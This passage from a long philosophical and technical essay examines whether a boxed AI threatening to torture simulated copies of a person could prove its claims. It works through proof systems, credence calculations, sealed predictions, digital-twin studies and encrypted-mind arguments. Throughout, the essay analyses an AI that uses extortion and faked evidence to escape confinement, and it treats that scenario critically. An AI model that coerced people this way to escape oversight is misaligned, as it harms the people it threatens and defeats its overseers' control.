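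Resettable soundness protects a verifier only from a prover who can rewind it but can't read it. Someone who runs a copy can both rewind and read it, and can use its secret key to predict every challenge. The protocol's simulator also shows that a forgery is possible, because the simulator needs only the verifier's code. A copy would benefit from resettable soundness only on a machine whose owner could restart her without seeing inside, and the threatener has no reason to put her there.

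### A proof that needs no random numbers

If the verifier uses no random numbers, the threatener has none to predict or control. In 1994, Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that zero-knowledge proofs need both interaction and some chance of error. Ilango gets around this by relaxing the definition, which normally requires that a simulator exist. He requires only that a chosen system of axioms have no short proof that no simulator exists. He told Scientific American, in *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*, that a system whose insecurity nobody can prove is "basically secure for all practical purposes."

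To prove that a puzzle has a solution, his method works roughly as follows.

1. Choose a second puzzle that has no solution, but for which the standard axioms of mathematics provide no short proof of that fact.
2. The prover proves that at least one of the two puzzles has a solution, using a kind of proof that doesn't reveal which.
3. Since the second puzzle has no solution, the first must have one. No valid proof of a false statement exists, so soundness is perfect.
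4. If the second puzzle did have a solution, someone who knew it could write the same proofs without having solved the first, and would be a simulator. To rule out a simulator, one would have to prove that the second puzzle has no solution, and step 1 guarantees that there is no short proof of that.

The method relies on three unproven conjectures, which Ilango considers very plausible. The verifier reads one file and tosses no coins, so rewinding her achieves nothing. Unlike a film from the cave, the file can also convince the target's friends or the police, because they can check it for themselves.

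Ilango's verifier has to process the whole statement, so his method wouldn't give the target a short proof about a long run. The proof would also show only that a correct trace exists, and for a public program and input, that trace exists even if nobody ever computes it.

A copy would have to check the file on a simulated laptop, and if the laptop computes "reject", the threatener can make its screen show "accept". Even outside a simulation, a proof system's soundness depends on the program that checks the proofs. Nethermind's *we verified the verifier* warns that a malicious verifier could accept invalid proofs, and reports that the company had time to formally verify only one of the properties on its list. A complete verification would show that the program is correct, but a copy couldn't tell whether the threatener's machine was running that program.

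The skeptic could do the arithmetic by hand. The threatener could then fool her only by changing what she sees on the paper or what she remembers of the previous line. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, calls such interference mind control and distinguishes it from simulation. Descartes imagined a demon that could make him doubt that two plus three is five, and that demon would be just as much of a problem for someone with an ordinary brain. Chalmers concedes that simulation makes mind control easy, since code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

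Phoning friends would at least increase the computing power needed for the deception. Chalmers thinks simulating one person in a room for a few minutes would not take much, and Armstrong's threat requires little more than such a simulation. Simulating a convincing day of phone calls and news would require detailed models of many other people, unless the threatener resorted to mind control.

### If the check passes, does a copy exist?

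Suppose the target's check passes. If she is the original, her computer is an ordinary one, and the proof is as good as it would be for anyone else. If she is a copy, the check may be worthless, but at least one copy exists, because she is one, and she knows that it is conscious. So the most important part of the threat, that copies exist, seems to be true even if the threatener controls a copy's checker.

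Nobody seems to have published this argument about proof checkers, but it follows from the definitions, and Bostrom reasons the same way. In his simulation argument, he concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will probably die out before it can run large numbers of simulated people, civilizations that can do so almost never do, or we are almost certainly simulated. He relies on evidence about how powerful computers could become, and critics object that we can't trust that evidence if we are simulated. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third possibility is true anyway, and if we aren't, the evidence is good.

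Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, shows that this reply establishes little. Someone in a simulation can be confident that at least one simulation is possible, but can't infer that there are many, because giving one observer the impression that huge computers exist would be far easier than building them. In Birch's analogy, you hear that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but only people without it reliably hear the true figure. He argues that you can't then simply put your own chance of carrying it at 60%. A proof that the target has been simulated a million times leaves her in the same position, because she can rely on that number only if she is the original.

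Birch's objection doesn't affect the claim that at least one copy exists, but that claim has a different weakness. If the target is the original, the proof shows that the stated program ran, but the program might be a chatbot. Whether she is the original or a copy, she can conclude only that somebody ran some program. To conclude that a copy of her exists, she also needs good evidence that the program models her.

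Suppose for the moment that she has that evidence, and that before the check she thought there was a 1% chance that the threatener was running the program. If it is, the check passes. If it isn't, let q be the chance that the check passes anyway because of a bug, malware or a flaw in the proof system. After a pass, her credence that a copy exists should be

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q).

If q were only Sable's soundness error, the remaining doubt would be about one part in 10^29. Her credence is 99.99% if one check in a million passes by mistake, 91% if one in a thousand does, and 50% if one in a hundred does. The chance that the checker is broken is therefore a much better reason for doubt than the soundness error. The possibility that her checker is simulated doesn't increase q, because it can be simulated only if somebody is simulating her.

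A passed check is evidence that copies exist because a pass would be very unlikely if there were none, and that remains true even if a rigged checker produced the pass. This answers the objection that a target who thinks she is a copy because the check passed loses her reason for thinking so, since a copy's checker could be rigged. The objection resembles one about Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived brains that some physical theories predict will form by chance. Chalmers follows the physicist Sean Carroll in holding that nobody can stably believe she is a Boltzmann brain, since the belief would undermine the physics that supports it.

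The check gives much less support to the details of the threatener's claim. Suppose the target divides her 1% equally between two stories. In one, the threatener ran the stated program a million times. In the other, it is running a single copy of her on a different program and has rigged the copy's checker to accept a false proof of a million runs.

| Explanation | Before the check | Chance that she sees a pass | After a pass |
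|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies, as stated | 0.5% | 1 | 66.7% |
| One copy with a rigged checker | 0.5% | 1/2 | 33.3% |
| No copies, and something is broken | 99% | 1 in a million | 0.01% |

The 1/2 comes from Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle. If there is one rigged copy, the target is equally likely to be that copy or the original, whose own laptop would reject the false proof. With more rigged copies, she is more likely to see a pass, so a pass can at most double the odds of the threatener's story relative to any rigged-copy story. The check has raised her credence that copies exist from 1% to nearly 100%, but she has learned little from it about how many there are or which program they run on. A copy also can't learn from the check who is running her. In an earlier example, the target's own friends ran copies who read the same threat.

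A threatener wouldn't gain much by fooling a copy, because a copy can't let it out of the box. It might still do so as a rehearsal, to find out whether a proof would persuade the original before spending money on a real one. If it only wants the copies to match the original, it can replay to them what she saw when she checked a genuine proof, and then their evidence is as good as hers. Birch makes a similar point about Elga's cases, using a brain in a vat that sees bananas in a different color. Someone who might be that brain can't trust her beliefs about the color of bananas, but her other beliefs about the world are unaffected. Similarly, the target has to doubt the result of her check only if copies might see a different result than the original does.

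The figures change much more if the program might be a chatbot. Suppose she assigns a 5% chance to the threatener having run a chatbot and honestly proved it, and lowers the last row of the table to 94%. If the proof passes, the chatbot case has a probability of 87%, and the chance that any copy exists is 13%.

### Why no proof covers the moment of reading it

The most frightening proof the threatener could send would show that a copy is reading that same proof. In practice, the threatener can't make one because of how commitments work. This argument doesn't depend on any published theorem.

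If a copy reads the proof, the proof is part of her program's input. The threatener has to hash that input and the trace to make the proof, so any change to the proof changes the hash, which changes the proof again. This is like writing a letter that correctly states its own checksum. With a two-digit checksum, the writer could try all 100 possibilities, but a 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values, and the threatener would have to rerun the copy for each attempt.

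Khovratovich and colleagues avoided a similar circularity in their attack by giving a circuit its own hash as an input, which worked because the hash covered only the circuit. The threatener could likewise leave the proof out of both the hashed input and the proven part of the trace, but then the proof would not show what the copy was reading.

The prover can, however, cover a copy's simulation almost up to the moment she reads the proof. It can pause her just before she opens the file, prove everything up to that point, and then let her continue. She wouldn't notice the pause, even if it lasted a year. The original gets the same file, so she and the copies all read a proof about copies who had not yet read it.

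A skeptic might try to use this gap. Under INDIFFERENCE, only copies in her present situation count, and she has now read the proof. The threatener may have run a million copies and stopped them all before they read it, to save electricity. If so, she is the only one who has read it and must be the original.

Supposing that the copies kept running but were shown blank screens is a weak defense for the skeptic. If that were true, she would almost certainly have been one of the million copies and seen a blank screen. Seeing the proof is a million times more likely if everyone saw it. Even if she had started out thinking blank screens were 99 times more likely than a proof for everyone, the odds of blank screens would now be only about one in 10,000. With a single copy, seeing the proof would be only twice as likely if everyone saw it, so this defense helps her most when there are few copies.

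Copies that the threatener has stopped altogether see nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether the target can treat her own survival as evidence in the same way. If she can't, she has to guess whether the threatener kept the copies running. It would still be risky to ignore every copy that isn't proven to be running now. Bostrom's reply to the suggestion that we live before any simulations exist is that if everyone guessed this, almost everyone would be wrong. If a million copies did go on to read the proof and all reasoned as the skeptic does, only the original would be right.

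The threatener can also send a second file a minute later that proves copies read the first. The target can raise the same doubt about the second file, but that doubt concerns only the last minute.

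## Does the program model you? Sealed predictions and digital twins

None of the proofs so far shows whom a program resembles. To support the third claim, that the program faithfully models the target, the threatener could show that it built the program from data about her, or that the program can predict what she will do.

### Signed scans and signed emails

In the earlier registry example, witnesses watched a clinic convert a scan of Dave's brain into weights. A proof could replace them. The clinic would sign the raw scan, and the threatener would prove that a published conversion program had produced the threatener's weights from a file signed by the clinic. With a zero-knowledge proof, Dave could check this even if the threatener kept the scan secret.

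Dave would still have to trust that the clinic scanned him and not another patient, that the scanner recorded what was actually inside it, and that nobody stole the signing key or got the clinic to sign a made-up file, because the signature would look the same if any of these were false.

A signed brain scan would be worthless if someone could trick the scanner into signing a made-up file, as happened with Nikon's Z6III camera. Nikon added a signing function to the camera in August 2025 so that people could confirm a photograph was authentic. The photographer Adam Horshack found that he could put an image into a raw file from another camera and get the Z6III to sign it through its multiple-exposure feature. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's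 *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch.

Without a scan, the threatener might use signed emails or medical records. The signatures could show that the data came from the target, but not that there was enough of it to reproduce her. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent something plausible. An *emulation*, as the report uses the term, also reproduces the internal causes of a person's behavior at some chosen level of detail. It would either find the actual memory or report that it had none.

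### How much a text terminal can carry

Some readers made a similar point when they doubted that Armstrong's AI could rebuild Dave through a text terminal. One compared the task to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Another replied that the AI could collect the data after escaping, in which case the threat would be about future copies.

The objection is strong while the AI is still in the box, however intelligent it is. If Dave has never typed the name of his first teacher, and nothing he has typed depends on it, the AI can't work it out by reasoning.

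One reader suggested that the AI could still simulate conscious people who believed they were living ordinary lives. Such a person might read the threat and be afraid. But he would remember a different childhood from Dave's, so Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle gives Dave no reason to think he might be that person. However, the simulated person could wrongly reassure himself with the same argument.

### What brain emulation can do now

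Emulating Dave would require a detailed record of his brain, which nobody can make yet. Zanichelli and colleagues assessed the state of the field in September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring maps that show individual connections | Computer models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems | Simulated worms reproduce basic behaviors |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Whole-brain models predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
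| Mouse | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex, with wiring that an algorithm inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale runs on supercomputers, as tests of feasibility |

Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. The human-scale simulations use simplified neurons, and they can't model any particular person because nobody has a wiring map of a whole human brain. A threatener with enough computing power to run a brain-sized simulation would still lack the data to make it resemble the target.

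Even a complete map wouldn't be enough, because nobody can reliably infer what neurons do from how they connect. Recording their activity is even harder. No method has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually at the same time, even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult for whole mammalian brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". A superhuman AI might emulate a human brain sooner, but it would still have to measure one.

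Making a wiring map also destroys the brain, because researchers cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image them. A living target can therefore be sure that nobody has mapped her brain this way. If the threatener convinced her that it had such a map, she would have to conclude that she was a copy and that the original was dead and could no longer be threatened.

### Sealing 20 predictions

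A threatener that can't show where its program came from could try to show that it works.

1. The target writes 20 questions, each with two possible answers, and sends them to the threatener.
2. The threatener's program predicts her answers. The threatener adds random characters to the list, hashes it, and sends her the hash.
3. She chooses her answers.
4. The threatener reveals the list and the random characters. She checks that they produce the same hash, then compares the predictions with her answers.

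There are only 1,048,576 possible lists, so without the random characters she could work out which one the threatener had sealed and answer differently to spoil the test.

If the program has the same chance *p* of predicting each answer, and the questions are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability *p*^20. The last column of the table shows how much a perfect score favors a model with 99% accuracy over the model in that row.

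| Accuracy on each question | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Odds in favor of the 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | About 1 in a million | 860,000 to 1 |
| 80% (a rough model) | 1.2% | 71 to 1 |
| 95% (a very good model) | 36% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 99% (near-perfect) | 82% | |

A perfect score almost rules out guessing, but it is much weaker evidence that the program is an emulation rather than a good statistical model. In the illustration at the start, the target gave the third claim a probability of 20%. If the only alternative is a rough model with 80% accuracy, a perfect score raises that to 95%. A target who knows the state of brain emulation might start at one in a thousand, and a perfect score would raise that to only about 7%.

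More questions would help distinguish programs by their accuracy. On a 100-question test, a program with 99% accuracy would get at least 95 right 99.9% of the time, while one with 80% accuracy would do so about once in 50,000 attempts.

She should also choose the questions carefully. If 95% of people would give the same answer to each one, a program that knew nothing about her could get a perfect score 36% of the time by predicting the popular answers. Questions about private memories would be much better.

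In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that people can base a choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an odd or even number of letters. He calls predicting someone's choices "you-complete", meaning that a machine that could do it reliably would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. He also takes seriously the possibility that chaos or the limits of quantum measurement prevent anyone from copying a mind perfectly.

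The target could ask 20 questions like the one about the friend's name. If her diary didn't mention the answers, a model built from it would have to guess, so a perfect score would favor a near-perfect emulation over the diary model by 860,000 to 1 instead of 71 to 1. She would have to avoid facts that someone could look up, since a stolen school record would also give the right answer. Her mistakes can help rule out a lookup. If she misremembers her old street number and the program predicts the same wrong number, it probably didn't get it from a database.

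The test doesn't work if she is already a copy. The threatener can let her answer, rewind her to before it sent the hash, and seal the answers she gave.

### Opening only the winning envelope

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) made 12 documents with the same hash, naming Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, among others, as the winner. They published the hash a year before the election and said it came from a document that named the winner. After the election, they could have revealed the right document and thrown away the rest. They explained the trick on the same page, as a warning against the hash function MD5, which cryptographers had broken in 2004. A PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC could give two chosen documents the same MD5 hash in under two days.

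The target can prevent this by insisting on a hash function that nobody is known to have broken. But the threatener could still seal every possible list separately and post the hashes under different names. At 32 bytes each, all 1,048,576 hashes would take up only about 34 megabytes. Once it learned her answers, it could open the matching list and never mention the others.

She should therefore accept only one hash from the threatener, and only before she answers. If she also keeps her answers secret until the threatener has opened its list, a threatener with a million sealed lists won't know which one to open. She should count a refusal to open the list as a failed test.

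These precautions don't help if the threatener tests many people. If it guesses the answers of a million people, about one of them will see 20 correct predictions, and it can send the threat to that person alone. With a rough model that is 80% accurate, it needs to test only about 87 people to expect one perfect score. The target can't see the failed tests, but she can ask for another 20 questions. A threatener that guessed would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right, and one with the rough model would have a 1.2% chance.

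### How well digital twins predict people

A *digital twin*, in this research, is usually a language model that reads a person's interview or survey answers and then answers new questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took the survey again two weeks later to show how consistent they were. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original study found the twins to be 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers.

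A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. It predicted participants' exact answers 72.8% of the time from their interviews and other survey answers. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The interview alone gave 69.4%, and the model still got 67.1% with 80% of each transcript removed. A full interview was about 6,500 words, which Dave could easily type into a terminal. His AI might therefore learn enough to predict many of his opinions, even though it couldn't emulate him.

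Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on this dataset, twins had an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins.

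Other researchers have varied the data or the method. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tests twins that get a selection of the Twin-2K-500 answers instead of the full transcript. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) uses a long-running German household survey, with more than 900 questions and answers per person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gives two models short profiles of Europeans.

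| Study | People and questions | Twins' results | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, revised | 1,052 Americans, 150 survey questions | 72.8% exact matches | 60.4% with demographic data only |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 Americans, 164 outcomes | 74.8% closeness, correlation 0.20 | 74.6% and 0.15 with demographic data only |
| *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* | Twin-2K-500, two waves of answers | 62.3% and 62.6% exact matches | 57.3% and 55.8% with the full transcript |
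| Kinzinger and Hartmann | 500 Germans, 183 questions | Up to 78.8% closeness, correlation up to 0.59 | |
| Suchecki and Florès | 14,000 Europeans, 15 questions | Correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the person | 0.59 and 0.55 with the expected answer for the person's profile |

Closeness percentages aren't hit rates, so they don't belong in the calculation for 20 questions. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 62.9%, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

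The correlations measure how well the twins capture differences between people, and they are low in two of the three studies that report them. Suchecki and Florès found that their models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were. A threatener using such a model would be running a million copies of a typical man of Dave's age, country and opinions.

The newest results, from the revised study by Park and colleagues, are better in that the twins agreed with the real person more often (73% of the time) than with a model given no personal information (64%). Peng and colleagues had found their twins' answers closer to the generic model's than to the real people's. A better language model probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the correlation never rose above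 0.232. The questions may matter more, because Peng and colleagues deliberately included new kinds, while the interviews in the other study stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The survey also shows that even a real copy would be unlikely to pass. Suppose the threatener made a perfect copy of the target two weeks ago. On questions like these, it might match her answers only as often as people match their own earlier answers, which is 79.5% of the time. It would then get all 20 right about 1% of the time, compared with 0.17% for a twin that is right on each question 72.8% of the time. A perfect score would favor a copy over a twin by only about 6 to 1, and a failure would be almost no evidence either way. This is another reason to ask about old memories, which should change less in two weeks than opinions do.

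### What a perfect score leaves open

The program that predicts the target's answers may not be the one the threatener runs as her copies. The threatener could use an excellent predictor for the test and a small chatbot for everything else. To link the predictions to the copies, the threatener would have to commit to the copies' program before seeing the questions, then prove that this program produced the predictions. With Sable, the proof would cover the integer version, which sometimes answers differently from the original. A large program could also contain a separate part that only answers test questions.

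Twenty correct answers are also weak evidence of how well the program predicts her in situations unlike the ones in the test. In the study by Park and colleagues, detailed interviews improved predictions of people's opinions but not of their choices in games with real money. In those games, the twins did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The target's decision about the threat involves high stakes and a situation she has never been in, so it may be more like the games than the survey. She also can't check how well the program predicts her behavior under torture, because nobody has tortured her.

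How much this matters depends on why she cares. If she is afraid that she is a copy, the program needs to match her only until she has read the threat and decided. If she cares about the copies because they are like her, she would also want to know whether they would stay like her during a thousand years of torture.

Aaronson sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone and a second copy of her, but his argument is about a predictor that responds to *every* situation as she would. A husband of 40 years might predict his wife's answers to all 20 questions without being a copy of her. A program could work out what a frightened woman would say without being frightened itself.

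## Is the program conscious? The encrypted mind

The threat's fourth claim is that the program is conscious. Asking the program doesn't help, because a faithful model would say that it was conscious either way. Looking inside it may not help the target either. If the program runs on encrypted data, it might be conscious and still look like noise to everyone who examines it.

### Drucker's encrypted brain

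Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on data it can't read. A toy version hides a number by adding a random multiple of a secret key, and recovers it by dividing by the key and keeping the remainder. With the key 101, 3 might become 4,043 and 5 might become 2,732. A computer without the key can add these to get 6,775, or multiply them to get 11,045,476. Someone with the key can divide these results by 101 to get the remainders 8 and 15, which are 3 + 5 and 3 × 5. As with proofs, additions and multiplications are enough to run a whole program. The toy scheme is easy to break, but in 2009 Craig Gentry found the first secure scheme for arbitrary programs.

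In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with applying encrypted computation to minds. Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Drucker asks whether it is also producing your consciousness.

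A threatener could still prove that an encrypted copy ran. Before destroying the key, it could prove in zero knowledge that the scrambled starting data was an encryption of a program with a certain hash. The later steps don't need the key, so it could prove those in the usual way. Once the key was gone, even the threatener couldn't find out what the copy had said. If Dave's colleagues searched the AI's memory for copies of him, they would find only random-looking numbers. They might notice the heavy computing load, since homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, as *Representation biases* (2025) points out.

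### Taylor's argument and the trilemma

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that the encrypted brain is probably conscious. She assumes that minds are real and that each possible physical state of the universe comes with exactly one mental state, though it may be impossible to work out which.

1. A digital computer can be conscious. One of her reasons comes from Chalmers. If someone gradually turned a brain into an unconscious simulation that behaved the same way, experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish, and both seem problematic.
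2. Secure homomorphic encryption is possible, even against quantum computers.
3. Encrypting a conscious program doesn't make it unconscious if the key is nearby. Otherwise a company could encrypt its simulated workers, decrypt their finished work, and get the results of conscious work that nobody had experienced doing.
4. Moving the key a centimeter farther away makes no difference. Repeating this step takes the key a light-year away.
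5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either, because a mind here can't depend on an event a light-year away that it has no way of observing.
6. The encrypted mind therefore knows what it is thinking, but someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't work that out in any feasible time.

The third step is the most important. If it is accepted, it becomes hard to say at what distance the key stops mattering. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why a reversible change of code would remove experience while leaving every result the same.

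From the sixth step, Taylor derives a choice among three conclusions:

- *Mind exceeds reality.* Even someone who knew everything real, including anything beyond physics, couldn't efficiently work out what the mind experiences. Taylor finds this the least intuitive option, because something seems to be computing the experience and there is nowhere for that computation to happen.
- *Reality has more computing power than physics.* Our universe might run on something more powerful than a quantum computer, to which the encrypted thoughts would be readable. Taylor sees the fewest conceptual problems here, but wonders why we would then find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing.
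- *Reality contains more information than physics.* High-level facts, such as what someone believes, would be part of reality in their own right, and nobody would have to reconstruct them from particles.

The second and third options both contradict strict physicalism, the view that physics describes everything there is.

The commenter J Bostock found the first option the most intuitive, and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state would let anyone efficiently compute its contents. Taylor answered that the observer in this option knows all of reality, not just the physics. Bostock also suggested that encryption only relabels the brain's states, so an observer who could find the brain's causal structure in the plain version should be able to find it in the encrypted one. Taylor replied that the encryption presumably makes the search intractable. She seems right, since anyone who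 could do the search efficiently would have broken the encryption.

Adele Lopez wanted to leave consciousness out and consider a simulated robot that "knows" facts about its surroundings. Lopez would choose the simplest of the many ways to map the computer's states onto the robot's knowledge. Taylor said she was mainly talking about beliefs anyway, and that explaining one agent's beliefs by how another agent interprets them leads to an infinite regress.

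Another commenter compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The air and light determine what an observer sees, even if nobody could efficiently compute it from the particles, and nobody concludes that rainbows are more than physical. Taylor replied that it isn't clear whether rainbows are hard to compute in this sense, and that any explanation of how we see them would also have to cover the encrypted case. The objection still looks strong, because Taylor assumes that the physical state determines the mental state, and her sixth step adds only that outsiders can't do the calculation.

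The target doesn't need to settle which of the three conclusions is true, because under any of them a threatener could hide conscious copies where no inspector would recognize them, provided Taylor's first five steps are right.

### Doubts about experience inside the encryption

Aaronson describes a variation by the physicist Daniel Gottesman in a later blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key that encrypts messages, but not the private key that decrypts them. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key, and lets it read the emails inside the encryption. If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she sees the emails in plain text, but getting their contents out would take exponential time.

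Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment that Alice would experience nothing inside the encrypted simulation. In Kosoy's informal sketch, a program is running only if history would have gone differently had its outputs been different, as judged by Alice's own model of the world. Alice can't predict how her choices would change the scrambled numbers, so by her model the program isn't running unless she knows the key. This makes the existence of an experience depend on what Alice knows about cryptography, which is hard to accept if the experience is pain.

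Wegloop and Vach's *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* relies on the fact that one encrypted message can hide two different texts. In its toy scheme, the numbers 31 and 16 stand for 1 and 1 if the key is 5, but for 3 and 2 if the key is 7. Their sum, 47, stands for 2 with the first key and 5 with the second, so one addition has done two sums. Similarly, in a single run of a simulated person, she could be watching a cat play with yarn or being asked her name, depending on the key. If matching behavior guaranteed a matching experience, the run would have to produce both experiences. Wegloop and Vach call this a contradiction and conclude that nobody can simulate consciousness.

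The obvious reply is that the run produces both experiences because it carries out both computations. Wegloop and Vach answer that, on this view, many ordinary physical processes would also produce large numbers of experiences, since people can interpret them as computations. But a functionalist can accept that the encrypted run produces both experiences and still reject far-fetched interpretations of rocks and rivers as computations. The argument also relies on a simplified encryption scheme that isn't secure. The argument is a better reason to worry about how many minds a run contains than to think that it contains none.

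In a 2014 talk, Aaronson explores another possible answer without claiming that it is true. A conscious system might have to keep amplifying microscopic events into lasting records, irreversibly and in a way that nobody could copy exactly. A computer has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", so one can predict what it will do without knowing about those microscopic events, except perhaps as a source of random noise. He thinks it is an open question whether brains have such a layer. If they don't, and if consciousness requires not having one, then neither the encrypted brain nor any ordinary digital copy is conscious.

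Under this proposal, the programs that are easiest to prove things about would be the least likely to feel anything. Sable can prove a run because its integer arithmetic gives the same result on any machine, whatever the atoms in the chip are doing. A threatener who converted a copy into that form would give it the clean digital layer that Aaronson suggests rules out consciousness.

### Proving that a workspace broadcast happened

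*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* presents a method for assessing AI systems despite this uncertainty. Researchers derive from each neuroscientific theory of consciousness the features a conscious system should have, then use these to decide how confident to be that a given system is conscious. Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* describes one such theory, global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized modules that work in parallel and share information through a single system. The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* gives two indicators derived from this theory: several specialized subsystems, and a workspace of limited capacity through which they share information.

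A threatener could prove that its program has such features if somebody first wrote them down as a computation. For example, somebody might label 16 parts of the program as modules and 1,000 of its numbers as the workspace. The threatener could then prove that, at least ten times in each simulated second, one module replaced the contents of the workspace and all the others read them at the next step. The trace contains all these values, so the proof would work as it does for any other arithmetic, even in zero knowledge.

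A few dozen lines of code would also satisfy that statement. Sixteen tiny routines could pass numbers through a shared list, and the proof that they did so would be valid, though hardly anyone would call the routines conscious. A stricter definition would exclude them, but deciding how strict it should be requires a theory of which broadcasts produce experience, and no proof about a trace can supply one.

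Suppose the target thinks the workspace theory has a 40% chance of being right and the program has a 50% chance of having a workspace. If the theory is wrong, she still gives the program a 25% chance of being conscious for some other reason. Her overall probability that the program is conscious is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 35%. A perfect proof that the workspace exists raises this to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%. To raise it further, the threatener would need a better argument for the theory.

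### What different theories would require

*Functionalism* is the view that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) describes a thought experiment in which someone gradually replaces a brain's neurons with electronic ones that do the same job. Hans Moravec thought the person's experience would stay the same, while John Searle thought it would gradually vanish. Marvin Minsky pointed out that a brain simulation would claim to be conscious, and asked why we should think it was lying. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues more cautiously that calling a program a simulation doesn't show that it is unconscious, because the machine running it might still have the same internal causal organization as the brain.

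A functionalist therefore needs to know how the program produces its answers. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. To cover every 30-word conversation in a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the table would need 10^90 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build it, but it shows that intelligent behavior doesn't guarantee an intelligent process. Aaronson asks whether such a table of your brain's responses would be conscious and, if so, why anyone would have to consult it for it to be conscious.

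The target could easily tell a lookup table from a simulated brain by their traces, because the table finds each reply with a single search. A proof about the trace is therefore much more useful to a functionalist than a perfect score on sealed predictions. But a trace is a list of values, and a functionalist cares about what caused them. A printout would contain the same values, and few functionalists would call the paper conscious. The target would need attested hardware that she can trust for evidence that a machine went through the steps.

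According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. *Consciousness* (2014) therefore argues that even a perfect simulation of a brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer itself is physical, but the paper predicts that it would break down into many small groups of components with little integration, partly because each component connects to only a few others. *AI and Consciousness* describes the theory as potentially more liberal about machines than its main competitors, since it implies that engineers could easily build highly conscious ones. These claims are compatible because, under the theory, consciousness depends on the hardware's wiring, which engineers can change without changing the program.

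A target who accepts this theory needs the chip's circuit diagram, which no trace contains, because the same program leaves the same trace on chips with different wiring. An attestation could tell her which model of chip the threatener used, and she could then ask the manufacturer how it is wired.

Others believe that only a living body can be conscious. Searle credits brains with special biological causal powers, although Aaronson complains that nobody says what these powers are. A more technical doubt about digital copies comes from Siegelmann's argument, cited in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), that networks with infinitely precise connection strengths could, in principle, compute things that no digital computer can. If brains exploit such precision, rounding every number to an integer would destroy it. According to the paper, though, the mainstream view is that a computer could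 in principle simulate the brain by standard methods. According to a calculation by Max Tegmark, quantum effects in the brain disappear within 10^-13 seconds, while the relevant neural activity takes at least a thousandth of a second.

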